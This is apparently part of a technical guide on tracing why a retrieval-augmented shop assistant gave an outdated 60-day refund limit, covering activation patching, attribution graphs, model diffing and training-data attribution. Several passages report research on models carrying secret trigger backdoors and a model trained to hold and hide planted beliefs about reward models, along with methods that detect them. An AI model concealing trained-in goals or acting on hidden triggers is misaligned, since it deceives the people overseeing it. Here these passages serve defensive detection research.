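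The same study also examined asking the model where its answer came from. Replacing the document in the cache after the model had answered never changed its reply about the source in the main tests. Copying in the cached question and answer from another run, with the same words but a different source, changed the reply every time. The reply therefore depends on information stored while the model was answering. These results don't show that such replies are reliable, because Afendulev and colleagues used only runs in which the original reply had matched the expected source.

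### The source of the 60-day answer

What these methods can establish in the shop's case depends on what was in the context. The table lists the expected results when the assistant answers "60 days".

| In the context | ReDeEP | Probe | What the shop could conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the current page | Unsupported | Memory | The model probably recalled the old limit, though it may have misread the page |
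| Only the old page, and the model can't recall the limit | Supported | Context | The model read the old page |
| Only the old page, and the model can recall the limit | Supported | Probably context | The source remains uncertain |
| Both pages | Probably supported | Probably context | The model probably read the limit, but removal tests have to show from which page |

ReDeEP assumes that the passages are accurate, so it would pass an answer copied from the old page.

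The probe's figures for Llama show how uncertain the third case is. The probe recognized about 98% of answers that had to come from a passage, but with decoys it wrongly attributed about 28% of remembered answers to context. If the two sources are equally likely beforehand, a verdict of "context" is right with probability

$$\frac{0.98}{0.98+0.28}\approx0.78.$$

The true figure may be lower, because the decoys were unrelated to the question, while the old page is about refunds and might cause the probe to make more errors.

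The shop can learn more, even with a closed model, by changing "60 days" to "45 days" in a copy of the old page and replaying the request many times. If the assistant now answers "45 days", it can read the limit from the page. If it still answers "60 days", the figure must come from memory or from other text in the context. But the edit creates a conflict that the original run didn't have, which may change how the model treats the page. An investigator with access to the weights can leave the page as it was and alter the model's activations instead.

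## Tracing an answer through the model's components

The figure "60 days" passes through many attention heads and feed-forward blocks between the old refund page and the answer. An investigator who has the model's weights can look for the components that carried it. Activation patching changes one activation at a time and measures the effect on the answer. An attribution graph breaks a single computation into small contributions and shows how they add up to one output token.

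### Copying an activation between runs

Activation patching compares the failing run with a matched run, which differs from it as little as possible but succeeds. Suppose both refund pages were in the failing prompt. For the matched run, the investigator changes "60" to "30" in the old page and leaves every other word alone. The two figures take up the same number of tokens, so everything else stays in position. The procedure is then:

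1. Run the failing prompt up to the point where the model is about to give the number. Record the logit difference, which is the logit of "30" minus the logit of "60".
2. Run the matched prompt, record the same difference and save the activations.
3. Run the failing prompt again, but replace one activation, such as the output of one attention head at one token, with the saved one. Let the model compute everything after it as usual.
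4. Record the new logit difference.
5. Repeat for other heads, blocks and tokens.

The restoration score compares the three differences:

$$R=\frac{D_{\text{patched}}-D_{\text{failing}}}{D_{\text{succeeding}}-D_{\text{failing}}}.$$

If the difference is 4 in the succeeding run, −2 in the failing run and 2.5 after the patch,

$$R=\frac{2.5-(-2)}{4-(-2)}=\frac{4.5}{6}=0.75.$$

Patching this one activation closes three quarters of the gap between the runs. "60" is about 7 times as likely as "30" in the failing run, but after the patch "30" is about 12 times as likely as "60".

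The preferred answer changes once the logit difference passes zero, which here requires a score of only 2/6, or 0.33. Two heads that score 0.75 and 0.40 could therefore each correct the answer alone. Their scores add up to more than 1, so they can't be read as shares of the blame.

Causal tracing is a version of activation patching that Meng and colleagues used in 2022 to study how models recall facts. The researcher adds random noise to the tokens that name the subject, so that the model can no longer recall the fact, then restores one clean activation at a time. The noise creates an artificial failing run, whereas the shop already has a real one.

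### How the matched run changes the result

A component can get a score only if its activation differs between the two runs. In this invented example, head A copies the number to the end of the prompt. Head B reads the status label on each page and affects which page head A copies from. The investigator compares each of two matched runs with the same failing run, which has a logit difference of −2.

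| Change in the matched run | Succeeding | Head A patched | Head A's score | Head B patched | Head B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old page's figure becomes 30 | 4 | 2.5 | 0.75 | −2 | 0 |
| Old page's label becomes "withdrawn" | 1 | 0.4 | 0.80 | −0.2 | 0.60 |

In the first comparison, the label is the same in both runs, so head B's activation is also the same and copying it changes nothing. The second comparison shows that head B contributed to the failure, which an investigator who ran only the first would miss. The two scores in the second comparison's row add up to 1.4 because part of head B's effect passes through head A.

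A matched run can also differ too much from the one that produced the bad answer. If the investigator used a question about delivery that the assistant had answered correctly, nearly every activation would differ, and a high score might reflect the change of subject rather than the cause of the error.

The direction of copying also matters. Suppose two heads both carry "60" and either one is enough to produce the wrong answer. Repairing one head in the failing run doesn't correct the answer, but copying either head's bad activation into the succeeding run makes its answer wrong. An investigator who suspects that a failure has more than one sufficient cause should therefore copy in both directions.

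Even the kind of prompt can change which layers causal tracing points to. A post on the Alignment Forum, *recall and regurgitation in gpt2*, applied the method to GPT2-XL, an early model with 48 layers. When the prompt was the start of a common phrase, information tended to reach the last token at around layers 10 to 15. When the model had to recall a fact about a subject, the transfer came at around layer 30. A refund limit that a model learned as a stock phrase might therefore leave a different trace from one it learned as a fact about the shop.

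### Building an attribution graph

Patching tests whichever places the investigator chooses. Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a method that instead starts from the output and works backwards. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains that individual units in a feed-forward block are hard to interpret because each tends to respond to many unrelated things. The researchers therefore train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the blocks' outputs from "features". A feature is a number that is zero for most tokens and often responds to one recognizable concept, such as Texas.

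If $x^{\ell}$ is the activation that enters layer $\ell$, the features $a^{\ell}$ and the reconstructed output $\hat y^{\ell}$ are

$$a^{\ell}=\text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}x^{\ell}),\qquad \hat y^{\ell}=\sum_{\ell'\le\ell}W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}a^{\ell'}.$$

JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero. Because of the sum, a feature in one layer can contribute to the outputs of all later layers. Training adjusts the weights *W* to minimize the reconstruction error plus a penalty that keeps most features at zero.

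The graph for one output token then takes five steps:

1. Replace each feed-forward block with its features. Add the part that the features fail to reproduce as an "error node", so that every activation matches the original run.
2. Hold the attention patterns fixed, so that each head reads from the same tokens, and as strongly, as it did in the original run. Fix the factors that rescale activations between layers too. The input to every feature is now a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes.
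3. Calculate the contribution of each source *s* to each target *t* as $A_{s\to t}=a_s w_{s\to t}$, where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s\to t}$ is the effect of one unit of it on the target's input.
4. Work back from the output token and remove nodes with little influence. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour.
5. Group features that play a similar role, and label the groups by hand.

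To find the total influence of a token in the prompt, the researchers turn the contributions into shares, ignoring their signs, then multiply along each path and add the paths. Suppose the output "60" gets 20% of its input directly from the "60" in the old page, 50% from a feature that promotes the word "60", and 30% from error nodes. That feature gets 60% of its own input from the page and 40% from error nodes. The page's influence is

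$$0.20+0.50\times0.60=0.50,$$

and the error nodes account for the other half, 0.30 + 0.50 × 0.40. Walker and Ewetz's method does similar arithmetic with pieces of text.

A graph describes the substitute network, so researchers treat it as a hypothesis and test it by suppressing or boosting features in the original model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports such tests on Claude 3.5 Haiku, using 30 million features. The model correctly named Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, Dallas features activated Texas features, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". The graph also contained a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the two-step path wasn't the only source of the answer. According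 to *ADAG* (2026), a separate analysis found very similar steps in Llama 3.1 8B.

### A traced wrong answer

Lindsey and colleagues also traced an error. When they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous one that he hadn't written. When they asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, it replied that it couldn't name one.

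In this model, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default in conversations, and features for familiar people and topics suppress them. Karpathy's name weakly activated some of the familiarity features, which seems to have prevented a refusal even though the model couldn't recall one of his papers. When the researchers suppressed the familiarity features strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

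The features at fault had kept others inactive, and an attribution graph normally shows only active features. The researchers found this mechanism by comparing questions about known and unknown people, so the choice of comparison mattered here too. They had to change the features by much more than their normal activations to get interesting effects, which they take as a sign that they found only part of the mechanism.

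### What the graphs leave unexplained

Lindsey and colleagues report gaining satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published cases from these successes, and they say that even those cases cover only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

Error nodes account for part of the remainder. Ameisen and colleagues tested their largest transcoder for an 18-layer model without error correction, and it gave the same next token as the original model on 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original model had answered correctly with less than 80% confidence. In one example graph, features linked 61% of the influence on the output back to the prompt. The other 39% came from error nodes, which have no inputs and no readable meaning.

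The fixed attention patterns are a bigger problem for RAG. A graph shows what information moved from one token to another, but not why the attention heads moved it. Ameisen and colleagues found many cases in which this made their graphs "essentially useless". In one, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly chose 1945 in a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The graph linked the answer "B" to the option labelled B, but didn't show how the model identified the correct year.

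The shop would probably have the same problem. With both refund pages in the context, a graph could link the output "60" to the old page, which removal tests can already do, but it couldn't explain why the heads attend to the old page instead of the current one. Activation patching is better suited to that question because the attention patterns after the patch can change, as they do when head B is patched in the invented example.

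The researchers also checked how well the graphs predict the effects of interventions. Across pairs of features, the influence shown in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching off the earlier feature. When they made the same change in the substitute network and in the original model, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged over further layers, so a short link in a graph deserves more trust than a long chain.

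### Graphs of failed RAG answers

In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026), Guo, Lin and colleagues applied this method to RAG. They gave Llama 3 8B questions from three sets, HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultihopQA, and used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to judge the answers. For each set, they built graphs for 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers. They combined the features at each token, so that each node stood for a token, and compared six measures of the graphs' shape.

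| Measure | What it counts | In correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Longest path | Steps in the longest chain of links | Higher |
| Average degree | Links per node | Higher |
| Density | Links as a share of all possible links | Higher |
| Disconnected triads | Share of three-node groups with no links | Lower |
| Branch triads | Share of three-node groups in which two nodes feed the third | Higher |
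| Maximum PageRank | Importance of the most central node | Lower |

*From Guo and colleagues.*

The pattern held in all three question sets, and the researchers report consistent results for Qwen3 8B. They conclude that correct answers come from deeper, better-connected computations that use the evidence more evenly. On MuSiQue, correct answers also had more of their activity in the middle layers (roughly 8 to 18), while incorrect ones relied more on the early layers.

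The six measures amount to fewer than six separate findings. For a graph with *V* nodes,

$$\text{density}=\frac{\text{average degree}}{2(V-1)},$$

so the two are the same measure whenever graphs have equal numbers of nodes. A graph with fewer links will also tend to have more disconnected triads. The interpretation of branch triads is doubtful too, because the paper defines them as two nodes feeding a third but takes a high share as a sign that information is spreading out.

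The researchers trained a classifier on half the graphs and tested it on the other half. On average, it detected wrong answers 11.53% more accurately than Llama did when asked whether its own answer was right. The 11.53% may be a relative improvement, since the paper elsewhere describes a rise from 56.5% to 61.6% as 9%. If so, when Llama's self-check was right 60% of the time, the classifier would be right about 67% of the time. The paper doesn't compare the classifier with other detectors that use activations, such as ReDeEP.

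Guo and colleagues then looked at 667 MuSiQue questions whose contexts mixed supporting passages with distracting ones. More of the influence ran between words of the question in correct answers, especially in early layers, while in incorrect answers more of it ran from the question to parts of the answer that matched the passages. They suggest that in the incorrect cases the model matched passages to the question superficially, without working out what the question required.

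To act on this, they changed the attention weights while the model was answering. In early layers, they multiplied attention among the question's tokens by 1.5 and attention to the passages by 0.5. In later layers, they multiplied attention between the question and the text generated so far by 1.5. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.6%. In one case, the model was asked which role a singer had played in a film. It first gave the singer's name, Tim McGraw, and after the change it gave the character's name, James Canter.

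### Do the differences cause the errors?

Comparing the graphs can't resolve this, because the correct and incorrect answers came from different questions. A hard question might produce both a poorly connected graph and a wrong answer, without one causing the other. A fairer test would sample several answers to the same question and compare the graphs of the right and wrong ones.

The change in attention weights is better evidence because it altered the computation and more answers came out right. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.6%, a net gain of about 34 questions. That is unlikely to be chance unless the change switched about 300 or more of the 667 answers between right and wrong, but the paper reports only the totals, not how many answers switched. The researchers used the same 667 questions to find the pattern and to test the remedy, so the gain may be smaller on new questions.

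Even a reliable gain would not show why accuracy improved. The researchers made three changes at once and ran no control, such as scaling attention to randomly chosen tokens by the same amounts. Paying less attention to distracting passages might improve accuracy regardless of what caused the errors. The paper also reports only accuracy after the changes, not whether the graphs of the corrected answers became deeper or better connected. To support the causal claim, the researchers could apply the opposite changes to correct answers and see whether they fail in the expected way.

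For now, the study identifies both a pattern that accompanies errors on multi-step questions and a way to correct some of those errors. These findings would be hard to apply to the coat question, where the model may have understood the question but copied the figure from an outdated page. The graph for that answer could look like that of a correct one.

### When other components take over

Disabling a component can have little effect because other parts of the model compensate. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), a study of the small model GPT-2, found attention heads that copied a name to the output and "backup" heads that took over when the researchers disabled the first group. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that when one attention layer was removed from a larger model, another layer made up for some of the loss.

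Suppose head A adds 3 to the logit for "60". When the investigator disables it, head C, which had contributed nothing, adds 2.5. The logit drops by only 0.5, so head A looks unimportant even though it supplied the figure in the failed run. The but-for test fails here because this is a case of pre-emption inside the model.

The investigator can avoid this by holding later components at their recorded values while disabling head A, which gives the full drop of 3. That figure is head A's contribution to the original run, while the drop of 0.5 is what would happen if an engineer disabled the head as a repair. Both are correct, and anyone reporting on the failure should state which one they are giving.

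Compensation can also occur without a second component that supplies the figure. Lindsey and colleagues often saw features in late layers that lower the probability of the likely next token, perhaps to regulate the model's confidence. If "60" loses support from head A, such a feature may weaken too, which offsets part of the loss. Patching in an activation from a matched run may cause less of this compensation than disabling the head, because the head still supplies a different number of days.

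### Several circuits for one answer

A circuit is a set of connected components that together produce a behaviour, and more than one circuit may fit the same evidence. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to search for every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour, and that a single circuit could have several interpretations.

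Nobody can run such a search on a large language model, but attribution graphs show a related problem. Ameisen and colleagues built graphs for the same prompt with two kinds of transcoder. The average path from the prompt to the answer had 2.3 steps with cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders, which treat each layer separately. On a prompt about capitals and countries, the per-layer graph contained a chain of seven steps, all Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer graph collapsed into the first layer. The researchers acknowledge that their simpler graph may omit steps that the original model takes.

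An investigator may not need to find the only true circuit. If two graphs both predict that suppressing a feature will turn "60" into "30", and it does, either graph is good enough to guide a repair. If they predict different results, an experiment can rule one of them out. But if they predict the same result for every test the investigator can run, the evidence can support that a circuit is sufficient to produce the answer, but not that the model used only that circuit. Lindsey and colleagues found several mechanisms working in parallel on almost every prompt, so there is reason to doubt a trace that shows a single path.

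### Locating a fact and editing it

If the 60-day limit came from the model's memory, tracing it to one layer would probably not show an engineer which layer to edit. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found that the layer where causal tracing located a fact was almost no guide to the layer where an edit worked best, and that editing other layers could change the fact just as well.

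The two tasks are different enough to explain this. Tracing finds an activation that carried the fact in one run, while an edit changes weights used in every run and can succeed anywhere along the fact's path through the model if it overrides what arrives from earlier layers. Another difficulty is that GPT2-XL moved information at different depths for different kinds of prompt.

Later work is more encouraging about some forms of localization. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) restricted edits to the components that look up a fact, rather than the ones that patching had linked most strongly to the output. These edits held up better when the researchers asked for the fact in another format. Finding the right stage of the computation may therefore help, but the engineer still has to test an edit on reworded questions and on facts it should not change.

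### Cost and model size

Activation patching takes one run of the model for each place tested. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, so testing every head once takes 1,024 runs. Testing every layer at every token of a 3,000-token context takes 96,000 runs. Investigators can save time by patching groups of layers and tokens first, at the risk of missing effects that cancel out within a group.

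*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) proposes an approximation that scores all components in one forward and one backward pass, without a matched run, and tests it on models of up to 32 billion parameters. The method's advantage over simpler scores depends on the task. In tests of finding important words in the input of Llama 3.1 8B, it scored 30.2 on film reviews, compared with 11.9 for the best alternative. On questions with a supporting passage, which are closer to RAG, it scored 74.8, compared with 72.4 for averaging the attention weights.

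An attribution graph requires a transcoder trained for the model being studied. The free software *circuit-tracer* can compute graphs for models that already have one. The larger demand per answer is human time. Lindsey and colleagues say that a trained person can usually understand the overall picture in one to two hours, with more time needed for follow-up experiments. If every attempt took that long and a quarter succeeded, each useful graph would take four to eight hours and explain only one output token.

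Claude 3.5 Haiku, the most capable model in these graph studies, was lightweight when Anthropic released it in October 2024, and the company hasn't disclosed its size. The open models in the graph studies are small. Guo and colleagues used models with 8 billion parameters, and *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used one with 4 billion. Ahmed and colleagues measured the contributions of heads and blocks in a 70-billion-parameter Llama but didn't build feature graphs. A company that rents access to a closed model can't use any of these methods on it.

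## Tracing behaviour to training data and weight changes

If the 60-day limit came from the model's memory, finding the components that carried it doesn't explain how the model learned it. To find that out, the investigator needs earlier versions of the weights or the training data. Suppose the shop runs an open model on its own servers and fine-tunes it every week on past conversations between customers and staff. Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller set of examples.

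### Finding the version where the failure began

The simplest test is to send the stored prompt to earlier and later versions and see where the wrong answer first appears. If version 0 answers 30 days and version 16 answers 60, the investigator can test version 8, then the middle of the half that contains the change, and so on. Four tests are enough to find the update after which the answer changed.

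Each test has to measure a failure rate. If that rate is 5%, a test of 59 replays misses the fault about 5% of the time, and one miss sends the search into the wrong half. If the fault arrived with version 1, all four tested versions are faulty, and the chance of at least one miss is $1-0.95^4\approx0.19$. The search also assumes that the failure appeared once and stayed. If it appeared, went away and came back, the search finds only one of the two dates when it appeared.

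If version 7 answers correctly and version 8 doesn't, with the same prompt, settings and serving software, the change in the weights caused the difference. The test doesn't show which of that week's conversations were responsible. It also doesn't show whether the update introduced the 60-day figure or only made the model rely more on a figure it had already learned. Replaying the question on both versions without passages helps distinguish these two cases. If version 7 also answers 60 days without them, the update probably changed how the model uses its context.

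### Comparing the two versions

Researchers call the comparison of two models "model diffing". *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) likens it to version control, software that shows which lines of code have changed. A list of changed weights is much harder to read than changed code, because fine-tuning can alter billions of numbers by tiny amounts. Researchers therefore look for patterns in the weights, activations or features.

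For a weight matrix *W*, the difference between versions is $\Delta W=W_{\text{new}}-W_{\text{old}}$. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits it into simple parts:

$$\Delta W=\sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^{\top}.$$

Each part responds to activations along the direction $v_i$ by pushing the layer's output along $u_i$ with strength $\sigma_i$. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) keeps the 20 strongest output directions from each of two matrices per layer. It records how closely the model's activations align with each direction during ordinary chats, then flags any request whose alignment falls outside the usual range.

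The method was tested on models with a backdoor, a behaviour that training has tied to a secret trigger phrase. In nine setups, it flagged 93% to 100% of the answers to prompts containing the trigger, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of ordinary prompts. Trigger phrases are unusual inputs, though. An ordinary question about returning a coat could stay within the normal range even if the update caused the wrong answer.

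To compare activations, the investigator runs both versions of the model on the same text and subtracts one set of activations from the other. Any difference then comes from the weights.

To compare features, researchers train a network called a crosscoder on the activations of both versions. It learns a single list of features, but each feature has a separate output vector for each version. If these vectors are $d_i^{\text{old}}$ and $d_i^{\text{new}}$, the newer version's share of feature *i* is

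$$R_i=\frac{\lVert d_i^{\text{new}}\rVert}{\lVert d_i^{\text{old}}\rVert+\lVert d_i^{\text{new}}\rVert}.$$

A share near 0.5 means both versions have the feature, and a share near 1 means only the newer one does. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* extends this comparison to models with different architectures, whose weights can't simply be subtracted.

### Recovering what an update taught

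In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) tested whether an investigator could work out what a model had learned in fine-tuning without seeing the training data. They used 33 models fine-tuned for narrow purposes, such as believing false facts about baking or giving risky financial advice. For each model, they measured how its activations differed from the base model's at the first five token positions of 10,000 unrelated web texts, and averaged the differences at each position. They looked up which words the model associated with these averages, and also added the averages to the model's activations while it answered ordinary requests. With this addition, the baking model responded to a request for a joke with text about a method for baking cakes.

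GPT-5 received these activation results and could send five prompts to both versions. It identified at least the broad purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. Without the results, it did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. It got most of the details right for 30% of the models with the results and 1% without them.

These models were unusually easy to diagnose because each one's fine-tuning examples were so similar. When the researchers mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text, GPT-5 could no longer reliably identify more than the general subject. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace. The shop's weekly conversations cover many subjects, so its updates would probably be hard to interpret this way.

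Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, had more success with mixed data by comparing only the models' output logits. At each position in a set of web texts, they listed the tokens whose logits rose most after fine-tuning, then identified the tokens that appeared most often across the lists. Their method found more relevant words than the activation method at every mixture they tried, up to two parts unrelated text to one part fine-tuning data.

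They also applied it to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with 52 planted false beliefs about reward models, which are programs that score a model's answers during training. One belief was that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate. The model had also been trained to hide these beliefs. The most frequent tokens included words related to at least a third of the beliefs, such as "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language.

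The researchers matched the words to a list of 52 beliefs they already had. An investigator without the list would see "chocolate" and "aluminum" but wouldn't know what the model had learned about either. Some words, such as "math" and "Tech", might match one of 52 beliefs by chance, and a word list from a model without the planted beliefs would show how often that happens. The words also depended on the choice of text. Spanish text brought up color words, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish. The shop should compare its versions on refund questions as well as on random web pages.

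In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, that makes a fine-tuned model describe its own fine-tuning. They made 4,760 fine-tuned versions of a model, each of which kept mentioning a particular topic when the prompt contained a secret code. They trained the adapter on all but 100 of these versions and tested it on those 100. For Qwen3-4B, the model's descriptions of the topic averaged 4.76 out of 5 with the adapter. Its answers when asked directly scored 1.21, and guesses based on its answers to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38.

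The adapter did not work beyond the task it had learned. One trained to name the secret code instead of the topic failed on all 100 test versions for each of five models. An adapter trained on hidden topics was also almost useless for summarizing news that a model had learned. To use this method, the shop would need thousands of example updates similar to its own.

In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) adapted the crosscoder to small model updates. Ordinary crosscoders tend to miss these because most activity comes from features that both versions of the model share. They tested the method on 10 fine-tuned models of up to 9 billion parameters. In each, they added or subtracted the three features most specific to the newer version while the model answered questions. They found a feature connected to the fine-tuned behaviour in all 10 models, while older crosscoder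 designs did so in four to six.

The control experiment compared two identical copies of Llama. Every feature's share stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method showed no false difference. But identical copies are an easy test. Any real update changes many features, and it would be more useful to know how often the method points to a harmless one.

The original model correctly answered that professional bakers don't recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but it gave the opposite answer when the researchers added the feature found in the baking model. The update may therefore have strengthened something the original model could already express, rather than introduced a new behaviour. It's also possible that the added feature itself supplied the false claim.

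### Estimating the influence of one training example

Unlike these comparisons, training data attribution is meant to identify the conversation or web page from which the model learned the wrong figure. It estimates how the output would have changed if the training data had been different. The most direct method is to remove an example and retrain the model, but nobody can do this for each of the billions of documents used to train a large model.

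Influence functions, which Koh and Liang adapted from statistics in 2017, estimate the result without retraining. For a training example *z* and a measured output *f*, the influence is

$$\mathcal{I}(z,f)=-\nabla_\theta f(\theta^*)^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta^*).$$

The terms are:

- $\theta^*$ is the model's weights after training.
- $\nabla_\theta f$ is the gradient of the output, which measures how *f* changes with each weight. For the coat question, *f* could be the logit of "60" minus the logit of "30".
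- $L(z,\theta^*)$ is the loss, or how badly the model predicts *z*. Its gradient shows how *z* pulls on each weight.
- *H* is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives of the average training loss. It describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Its inverse converts the pull of *z* into a change in the weights, which is larger where the loss is flatter.

A positive influence means that giving *z* slightly more weight in training would raise *f*. Some papers drop the minus sign because they measure the effect of removing *z* instead.

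As an example, a model with a single weight *θ* learns a return limit from 100 pages, 99 of which give 30 days and one 60. If the loss on a page with limit *z* is $\frac12(\theta-z)^2$, training sets *θ* to the average, 30.3. Here *f* is *θ* itself, so its gradient is 1, and the Hessian of the loss is also 1. The gradient of the loss on the 60-day page is 30.3 − 60 = −29.7, so that page's influence is 29.7. Removing it should therefore lower the output by about 29.7/100 = 0.297, and retraining without it lowers the output by 0.3.

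With only four pages, one of which has the figure 60, the estimated drop is 5.6 and the true drop is 7.5. The estimate is too low because the formula assumes a small change to the training data, and removing that one page removes a quarter of it.

### Approximations for large models

The Hessian of a model with 8 billion weights would have $6.4\times10^{19}$ entries, making it far too large to store or invert. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) compares three methods that avoid this problem, all of which also compress the gradients. GradSim ignores the Hessian and checks whether the two gradients point in the same direction. TrackStar estimates the curvature from the gradients themselves, one block of weights at a time. K-FAC treats each layer separately and builds its part of the Hessian from two much smaller tables.

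Even an exact calculation would rest on assumptions that usually don't hold for language models. The formula requires training to have reached a true minimum of the loss, but developers tend to stop before that. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, the usual mathematical fixes estimate something other than the effect of removing an example.

Overdetermination is also a problem in training data. If the model learned the 60-day limit from 50 web pages, removing any one of them may change nothing, so each page's influence can be near zero. An investigator should therefore estimate or test the effect of the pages as a group.

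Researchers have applied influence functions to fairly large models. In 2023, Grosse and colleagues used a version of K-FAC on models with up to 52 billion parameters. In 2025, Chang and colleagues used TrackStar to search more than 160 billion tokens of training text for an 8-billion-parameter model.

### Searching the training text for a match

Another approach, which takes less computation, is to search the training data for text that resembles the answer. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025 for its open OLMo models, searches trillions of tokens for exact matches to parts of an output and returns them within seconds. It can do this because the institute publishes the training data and has built a searchable index of it.

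A match shows that the text was in the training data, but not that it caused the answer. "You can return it within 60 days" probably appears on thousands of websites. Even if the search finds the sentence on the shop's old page, the model could have learned it from another site or taken it from a passage it was given during the failed run.

The lack of a match in the training data is also weak evidence. In *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them*, Wuhrmann, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025) had Pythia, a 6.9-billion-parameter open model, continue 160 extracts from Wikipedia articles on specialist subjects, five times each. They collected 4,701 six-token runs in which the model gave every token a probability of at least 90%. Only 41% of these runs appeared word for word in the training data. About 20% appeared at least once but fewer than 50 times, few enough for someone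 to read the sources. Some matches may be missing because the model and the search index split text into tokens differently, but a model can also confidently produce wording it has never seen.

### Checking influence estimates by retraining

Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence functions on models small enough to train twice. They removed every sentence with a certain property, such as a grammatical pattern or the two names in a fact, and trained a second model on the rest. They kept the test questions that the first model got right and the second got wrong, since the removed sentences had probably made the difference. For each of these questions, they then counted how many of the ten sentences ranked most influential had the property.

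For the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens, up to 86% of the top ten results had the right property for sentences like "There are few cars", but at most 30% did for sentences like "The boy hurt himself". For facts, the best figure was 35%. A keyword search found the right sentences every time for "The boy hurt himself", but did worse than the best influence method on facts.

For a model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the most influential sentences for a fact mentioned only one of the two names in it, such as Paris without France, and 19% mentioned both. An investigator who traced the 60-day limit this way might mostly find pages about the shop or about refunds that don't mention 60 days.

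Retraining also showed how hard it is to isolate the source of a fact. Of the 3,221 facts that its training text supported, the Wikipedia model got about 660 right. After the researchers removed the supporting sentences and trained again, the new model still got about 400 of those right. It may have learned them from sentences that the filter missed, or inferred them from related text.

Other studies have found similar problems. Sindlinger and colleagues cite work on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters in which documents supporting a fact ranked among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of removing or reweighting training examples.

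These criticisms have reasonable replies. A training sentence can affect an answer without stating it. Many of the sentences counted as errors in the test by Sindlinger and colleagues were related to the question, such as "The boy hurt his knee" for "The boy hurt himself". The researchers retrained after removing every sentence with a given property, rather than just the ten a method had selected, so they didn't test whether those ten mattered.

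The choice of *f* may also be at fault. Kowal and colleagues reported in 2026 that the usual choice, the loss on a whole answer, finds examples about the general subject, while a measure of the specific trait finds more relevant ones. The shop therefore has a reason to measure "60" against "30" instead of the probability of the whole reply. Other methods follow the training process step by step and are meant to give estimates closer to the true effect of removal, but they're hard to run for many questions.

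*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes a broader test, the linear datamodeling score. Researchers retrain models on random subsets of the data and check whether the influence estimates predict those models' outputs. Such tests require a lot of computation. For *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), checking the estimates by retraining took about 5,700 GPU hours.

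*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that, because the methods can disagree, someone could choose the one that supports the claim they want to make. In a dispute over blame for a bad answer, the investigator should choose the method before seeing its results.

### What each method requires

| Method | Access to the model | Earlier version | Training data |
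|---|---|---|---|
| Replay on several versions | Text output | Yes | No |
| Comparison of logits | Scores for all tokens | Yes | No |
| Comparison of weights, activations or features | Weights | Yes | No |
| Text matching | Text output | No | Yes, with a search index |
| Influence functions | Weights | No | Yes |
| Retraining without suspect examples | Ability to train the model | Yes, as a starting point | Yes |

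Many developers publish a model's weights but not its training data. If the shop uses such a model, it can't calculate the influence of a web page in the original training data, but it does have its own fine-tuning conversations.

If the training set is small, the shop can retrain the model without the suspect conversations instead of using influence functions. Suppose 40 of the 2,000 conversations behind version 8 mention a 60-day limit. The shop can go back to version 7, repeat the update without those 40, and compare the failure rates. It should also repeat the update without 40 randomly chosen conversations, and run each variant several times with different random seeds, because training involves chance. If the answer is fixed only when the 60-day conversations are removed, they were a cause of the failure. Removing all 40 together also avoids the problem of conversations that can substitute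 for one another.

### What a customer of a closed model can do

A developer who rents a closed model can still replay the failed prompt on every dated version the provider offers, but has to do so before the provider withdraws the old version.

The developer can also run the same test questions on two versions of the model and ask another language model to describe how the answers differ. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, found that an improved method of this kind performed about as well as one based on internal features. It could reveal, for example, that the new version quotes exact figures where the old one referred customers to the policy page. The method only finds differences in behaviour, so it doesn't show what the provider changed. An open surrogate model can't show this either, because it has different weights and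 probably different training data.

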